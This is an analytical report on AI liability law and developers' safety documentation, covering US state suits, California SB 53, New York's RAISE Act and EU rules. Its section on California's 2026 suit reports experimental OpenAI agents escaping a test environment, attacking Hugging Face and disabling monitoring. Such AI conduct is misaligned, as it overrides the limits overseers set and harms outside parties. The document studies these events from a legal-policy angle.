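Harassment policies spread mostly before these decisions. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev report that by 1997 about 95% of American companies had grievance procedures for harassment and 75% had mandatory training. Federal guidelines had encouraged prevention since 1980, and a 1991 statute had exposed employers to larger awards. Personnel managers also promoted the policies as legal protection before the Supreme Court confirmed that they would work. This history is therefore good evidence that companies facing lawsuits will write rules they believe to be protective, but it doesn't tell us much about the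 effect of the 1998 decisions.

An employer that writes a policy may not follow it. Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of policies and procedures as a sign of compliance without examining whether they worked. In a 2003 article, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec called the result "cosmetic compliance". She argued that the law rewards companies for having compliance programmes despite little evidence that the programmes reduced misconduct, and that courts struggle to tell a serious programme from a low-cost imitation.

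Edelman's sample ends just after *Faragher*, so it provides little evidence of how judges have applied that defence since. Krawiec's argument is the more worrying one for AI, where judges know even less about which safeguards work. If a court would accept a one-page safety policy as proof of care, the home-repair company would have little legal reason to run 5,000 tests as well.

A harassment policy also differs from the records that Ramakrishnan worries about. An employer can copy a policy from its lawyers without learning anything about its own workplace, whereas a review of a chatbot's failures may uncover a danger that is expensive to remove. Employers' enthusiasm for policies is therefore a reason to expect plenty of written AI rules, but a much weaker reason to expect frank test reports.

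### Protecting hospital safety reports

Hospital incident reports are closer to those test reports, because a nurse who files one is usually recording that something went wrong. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and recommended legal protection for reports that would help prevent further errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

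Under the Act, a hospital can collect reports and analyses for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that looks for patterns across many hospitals. The material then becomes confidential and privileged in state and federal courts, with narrow exceptions. The patient's medical record and other original records remain available. An injured patient can therefore learn from the chart which drug a nurse gave, but generally cannot obtain the hospital's protected analysis of the error. The Ninth Circuit refused similar protection to the cruise line's safety committee in *Dowling*.

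In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act's protection did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to make. A legislature copying the Act for AI would also have to choose between protecting a report and guaranteeing that injured people can see it.

It is uncertain whether the Act led staff to report more. Federal inspectors reviewed the care of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and found that incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed them. The rules putting the Act into effect did not apply until January 2009, so this figure is better treated as a baseline, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that the Act failed. A review of patients from October 2018 found that hospitals had missed about half of harmful events. That looks like a large improvement, but the two reviews may not be strictly comparable,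 and in the meantime hospitals had also adopted electronic records and come under more pressure to improve safety.

The inspectors' explanation for the 2008 figure was that staff had not thought they were supposed to report most of the unreported events. This is evidence against lawsuits being the main cause of silence. Clear definitions and training can teach staff what to report, but legal protection can do little about that. The protection is also voluntary, and a 2019 inspection found that only 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with a patient safety organisation.

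A Danish reform produced a much sharper change. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports of dangerous incidents a year. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory, gave controllers who reported protection from punishment, and kept their reports confidential. They filed about 980 reports in the first year. Gradual changes in attitudes or technology can't easily explain such a large and sudden increase, so it is the best evidence here that law can change what people write down.

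Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so the result does not show which part of the reform mattered most. The controllers also mainly feared punishment and publicity, whereas an AI developer fears paying damages. Still, the result is rather more consistent with the view that records should be compulsory than with the view that companies will keep good records to protect themselves.

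### What AI developers have published since the first suits

AI developers' public documents have mostly become longer and more detailed. OpenAI's Model Spec grew from about 10 pages in May 2024 to about 63 in February 2025. The longer version came out after the *Garcia* suit against Character.AI in October 2024 but six months before the Raines sued OpenAI, so the Raines' lawsuit cannot explain the growth.

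OpenAI kept adding to the document after the Raines sued. In October 2025 it extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and in December it added principles for users under 18. These additions match the plaintiffs' complaints closely enough that the lawsuits probably had some influence. But journalists, parents and legislators were raising the same problems at the time, so OpenAI would have had good reason to respond even without a lawsuit.

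That October, OpenAI also disclosed that an estimated 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported that in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The 77% figure could help a plaintiff harmed by the earlier model. A company determined to stay silent would not have released it, although OpenAI had the advantage of announcing an improvement at the same time.

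Anthropic's constitution grew even more, from about 2,700 words in 2023 to about 23,000 in January 2026. The first wave of injury suits was against other companies, so lawsuits are unlikely to be the main reason for that growth. Anthropic uses the document in training, and developers have a reason to write long explanations if their models can follow them. New safety laws, competition for business customers and larger safety teams could also lengthen such documents.

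Other evidence points towards less disclosure. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores leading developers on how much they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the set of companies. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, especially about training data, where copyright suits are a greater threat than injury suits.

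None of these measures covers the records that matter most to Ramakrishnan's argument. A developer can publish a longer specification every year while its staff write fewer risk reviews or move their more candid discussions into meetings with lawyers. Like a harassment policy, a specification describes required behavior but seldom reveals how often the requirements are violated. Test reports are more informative, but the developer chooses which ones to publish.

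The coordinated suits in San Francisco could produce better evidence. If the plaintiffs obtain OpenAI's internal safety reviews from before and after August 2025, they could compare the number of reviews, how detailed they are, and how many involve lawyers. But the number could also fall because engineers had automated the work, or rise because the company was releasing more models. Instructions to staff about what to write, like GM's slides, would be easier to interpret.

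## How regulators and statutes treat written safety commitments

A company deciding what to write about safety faces legal pressures besides injury suits. A state attorney general can sue over a false safety promise without proving that anyone was careless. A legislature can require developers to write safety plans, or offer protection from lawsuits to those that do. A company that writes nothing avoids the risk of making a false promise, but it breaks the law where a plan is required and loses the protection where one is offered.

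### Safety statements as promises to the public

Consumer protection law is about whether a company misled people, not whether it took reasonable care. Suppose the home-repair company advertises that its chatbot never gives directions for working on live wiring, although the company's tests found that the chatbot does so once in every 5,000 relevant questions. Even if the company took every precaution a jury could ask for, the advertisement is false, and an official can sue over it before anyone is injured.

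The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds this power at the federal level and can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the policy it has followed since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed.

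The agency also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and in 2025 the agency finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000. This rule partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about silence, because a company needs test records before it advertises its safety, though it can still avoid that requirement by making no claims.

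Private people cannot sue under section 5, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Most states have similar statutes, and their attorneys general can often seek a penalty for every violation, including the first. *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*, a report by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions a 2024 settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, over allegedly misleading claims about its products. The company had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. A precise figure is easier to disprove than a vague boast, so the home-repair company should publish its own failure rate only if its test questions resemble the ones customers ask.

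### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls with the words "Not so." On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but largely identical suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states rely on several kinds of statement to prove it.

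The states cite the general assurance that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". This may be the weakest of the statements they cite, because courts often treat such praise as sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally. The states also cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, and assurances it gave to parents. These are stronger evidence, because a parent may well rely on them when deciding to let a child use the app.

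The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI made its best-known promise of this kind, which was to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling highly capable AI. Whether it kept that promise can be calculated. But breaking it would not necessarily make the promise deceptive, since OpenAI may have intended to keep it. The states would also have to show that the promise mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

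OpenAI answered with another safety statement. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and added that no system can be perfect. The second point is the more useful defence, because a company that admits its safeguards sometimes fail has promised less.

Texas sued OpenAI and, personally, Sam Altman on 23 October, in the closing weeks of Attorney General Ken Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". Texas wants up to $10,000 for each violation. Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that the state also wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT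 and require OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models.

When a statute sets penalties per violation, the total can be very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The New Mexico jury that decided against Meta counted 75,000 violations. If the home-repair company's false advertisement reached 20,000 Texans and a court counted each person reached as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, even though nobody was hurt.

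According to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026), Texas also interprets its deception law to mean that an old or obscure statement can be a violation even if no consumer saw it or relied on it. In its 2025 suit against the games company Roblox, the state cited a 2009 blog post and a 2013 magazine interview. A judge may well reject this interpretation when no customer could have read the remark. Until one does, a developer has a reason to take down superseded safety pages and keep private copies in case it has to prove what they contained.

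### When an internal rule proves that a public promise was false

A hidden system prompt can help to prove that something a company told its customers was untrue, although the prompt itself cannot mislead them because they never see it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. In July, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of "robust monitoring" and secure test environments while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

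The main objection to using company rules in negligence cases is that they may demand more than the law does, as Wal-Mart could argue about its manual in *Wright*. This objection has little force when a company is accused of deception, because a company can deceive the public by breaking a promise even if the law didn't require what it promised. But the state has to show that breaking the rule also broke the promise. If OpenAI told the public only that it monitored its experiments, breaking an unpublished rule about how often to check the monitors would not make that statement false.

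OpenAI's own disclosures also appear in the case. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), California's attorney general also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI responds that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found.

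The gap between 80 and 27 shows why disclosing some incidents can be riskier than disclosing all or none. The state could make that comparison only because OpenAI had published some of the incidents but not all. If OpenAI had published none, the state could still have challenged its general assurances.

Opponents can also use a company's frank warnings against it. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, seeking court orders rather than money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could not simply have omitted such risks, because securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks. Under California's Unfair Competition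 Law, private plaintiffs such as these groups must have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general.

### What SB 53 makes developers write

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

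The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for recognising a dangerous capability, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

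In a negligence case, a company's violation of its own rule is at most some evidence of carelessness. California's SB 53, however, requires large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation without having to show what a reasonably careful developer would have done. In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first prominent accusation that a developer had violated this requirement, over OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had announced that the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

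The developer still chooses most of what it has to comply with. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no threshold and names no safeguard, so a company could satisfy much of the list with a framework so vague that it is almost impossible to violate. The duty to justify changes publicly makes it awkward to weaken a strong framework later, but it doesn't improve a framework that was weak from the start. It may even make a developer more cautious about what it commits to in the first version.

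SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis for the California Legislature lists that exception among the late concessions, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception should reduce the legal risk of publishing an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

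SB 53's definitions leave large gaps. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm the Raines allege ChatGPT caused falls far outside that definition, as does a shock from a faulty socket. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face attack.

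### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version the following March. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to a tenth of those amounts. The two laws now resemble each other closely:

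| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main document | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
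| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New right for injured people to sue | No | No |

The new office is the most important difference between New York's law and California's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the office can make rules, and Davis Polk adds that it will enforce some provisions itself. An office that reads many developers' frameworks will soon recognise a vague one, and it may be able to require more detail through its rules. California left most of that work to its attorney general, who also has to police other industries.

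Critics think such laws help big companies. Kimura, interviewed by Fortune (2026) after the Hugging Face attack, argued that the cost of staff, policies and review committees could protect firms such as OpenAI from smaller competitors. The $500 million threshold addresses much of this concern, since a new developer below it is exempt from the framework duty. The objection would be stronger if business customers began to demand the same paperwork from developers of every size.

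### How compulsory documents affect private suits

Neither state lets an injured person sue for a violation of its law. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that follows its own framework can still be negligent.

An injured person might instead argue that a violation of SB 53 is negligence per se. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted attack with 60 victims could plausibly argue that lawmakers designed the statute to prevent that type of harm, but the home-repair user could not. Even in the attack case, a judge might hesitate, because the legislature required developers to keep their safety commitments but let each developer decide what to commit to.

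The documents will matter more as ordinary evidence. Plaintiffs can download the frameworks and risk summaries before they write a complaint. If a developer redacts a published document to protect a trade secret, it must keep the full version for five years, so a later plaintiff can ask for it in discovery. Developers also send confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally to California. SB 53 exempts those summaries from public records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask the developer for its copy.

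SB 53 may help prove an industry custom. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice". A plaintiff suing a smaller developer that has no published framework could quote that finding, although the company would reply that the legislature deliberately left smaller companies out.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will let injured people make more direct use of a developer's records. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and injured people will sue under those national laws.

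Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company can therefore be liable even if it tested the product carefully, though the test results may show how safe the product was.

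Most European courts have no equivalent of American discovery, so a company's internal test log would often stay private. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

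Suppose a home-repair company sells its chatbot in Germany from 2027, a user there suffers a shock, and a court orders the company to produce its tests on live wiring. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective, and the user does not have to show why the company refused. The user may still have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the shock. The American rule on lost electronic records is much gentler, because its severe penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of evidence.

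A company cannot disclose a test it never ran, so this presumption alone would give companies some reason not to test. Two other provisions weaken that incentive. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite any disclosure, the injured person need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the court then presumes it. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires, in which case the missing log can help the injured person more than a log unfavorable to the company would.

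Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation on training and testing and give it to regulators on request. Providers of the most capable models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching these duties since August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

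The heaviest documentation duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers will have to run a quality management system, build in automatic logging, and keep technical documentation for ten years. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Advice on replacing a socket is not on the high-risk list, so the home-repair company would not have these duties. For about a year after the directive takes effect, even providers of high-risk systems will be subject to its disclosure orders before they are required to create all the records a court might want.

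Hurwitz and Lu note that a provider that follows official European standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act those standards cover. This presumption protects the provider from regulators, but if its product injures someone, the presumption does not prove that the product was safe enough.

### Rewards for following government standards

Some American statutes go further and specify how compliance affects an injury case. Michigan law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the relevant part of its product met a federal or state safety standard. Texas law presumes the same in claims about a product's design or labelling, but only if the product met mandatory federal standards that governed the risk in question. A Texas plaintiff can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the federal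 government or misrepresented it.

Neither presumption would help the home-repair company, because a company can't earn either one by following its own rules, and no mandatory federal standard covers a chatbot's advice on wiring. Texas's exception for withheld information is still a useful model for AI, because it stops a company from hiding a danger from regulators and then relying on the weak standard that resulted.

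From 1996, Michigan also gave drug manufacturers much stronger protection, shielding them from almost all injury suits over medicines that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved. The state repealed that shield, effective February 2024, after years of complaints that injured residents had no remedy. A company that invests in paperwork to earn immunity therefore cannot be certain that it will last.

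Two other statutes come closer to rewarding a company's own documents. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain data breach suits if they can show that they wrote, maintained and followed a cybersecurity programme that fits a recognised framework. Texas's AI statute, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through internal review if it also substantially follows a recognised risk framework. This protection addresses companies' fear of looking for problems unusually directly, but it applies only to the attorney general's claims under that statute, not to a suit by an injured person.

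### Proposals for AI safe harbours

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to go on treating AI standards as evidence unless a legislature tells them to do more. Several bills would do so:

| Proposal | What the developer must do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Publish and update a model card and the model's specification | Immunity for errors when professionals use its AI to serve clients, unless it was reckless or worse |
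| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Publish safety and transparency reports | Protection from liability for catastrophes it did not cause intentionally or recklessly |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Meet standards set by an approved outside body | A shield against some injury claims |

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses have passed it. The bill would reward developers for the kind of documents this report covers, because its definition of a specification includes the instructions that set a model's intended behaviour. A doctor or engineer who used the model would remain responsible to the client. Supporters argue that professionals are well placed to check a model's answers, and could do so better if they knew how the developer meant it to behave.

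The home-repair user is not a professional, so the RISE Act would not protect the company from that user's suit. A developer could also accept ordinary liability in order to keep its specification secret, and developers with the most embarrassing specifications would have the most reason to do so. Critics also object that a patient hurt by a hidden flaw in a medical AI might be able to sue only the doctor, who had no way to find the flaw.

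The Illinois bill concerns much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it. It too will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. The argument for it is that a developer willing to publish its safety work should have predictable rules across the country and should not face ruin because a criminal misused its model.

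The case against the bill is stronger. California already requires the largest developers to publish similar documents, so Illinois would be giving up its residents' negligence claims in exchange for reports that mostly exist. The bill would also weaken developers' incentive to take care in the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

California's SB 813 would have required developers to satisfy an outside party. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, argues that ordinary negligence law works too late, because non-expert judges and jurors define reasonable care only after someone is hurt. By then the technology may have changed so much that developers learn little from the verdict. Fathom wants experts to keep the standard up to date and give companies a clear way to meet it.

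AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) raises two problems with that plan. Qualified independent auditors are scarce, and companies may produce paperwork instead of safety, which the article calls "accountability theatre". Both problems are real, but courts face them too, because they have to rely on the same small group of experts and can mistake good paperwork for good practice. Outside bodies could at least test the current model before release. The greater danger is that they would compete for developers' fees by being easy to satisfy.

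### How each approach changes the decision to write

These laws would affect the company in the hypothetical safety review differently. On the original figures, the home-repair company's costs were $80,000 without a written review and $200,000 with one, so it saved $120,000 by writing nothing.

Deception law would not change those figures if the company had made no public claim about wiring. If it had advertised its chatbot as safe for wiring questions, it would have to run the review to support the advertisement, or delete the advertisement at no cost. Deception law therefore encourages accurate public statements more than keeping records, and a cautious company may respond by publishing a vaguer specification.

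A legal duty to carry out the review directly changes the company's financial incentive. With a $1 million penalty for a missing review, the company would save money by writing one if it thought it had more than a 12% chance of being caught. New York's new office may therefore matter more than the size of the fine, because outsiders can't easily tell that a private test never happened, and a regulator that waits for an accident will miss most violations.

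A reward can also work if it makes writing a review cheaper than staying silent. Suppose a statute presumed that a company with a review had been careful, and that this cut the chance of liability after an accident from 60% to 25%. If jurors still doubled the award because the company had known of the danger, the review would cost $95,000 in total, more than silence would. If the statute also ruled out punitive damages, the total would fall to $57,500 and the company would write the review.

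Complete immunity would further reduce the cost of the review, to $20,000. But it would tempt the company to spend $2,000 on a report that looked similar and changed nothing. The company would save $18,000, while the expected harm to users would be $50,000 higher than after a proper review. A legislature could prevent this by granting immunity only if an independent tester had tried the chatbot and the company had fixed what the tester found.
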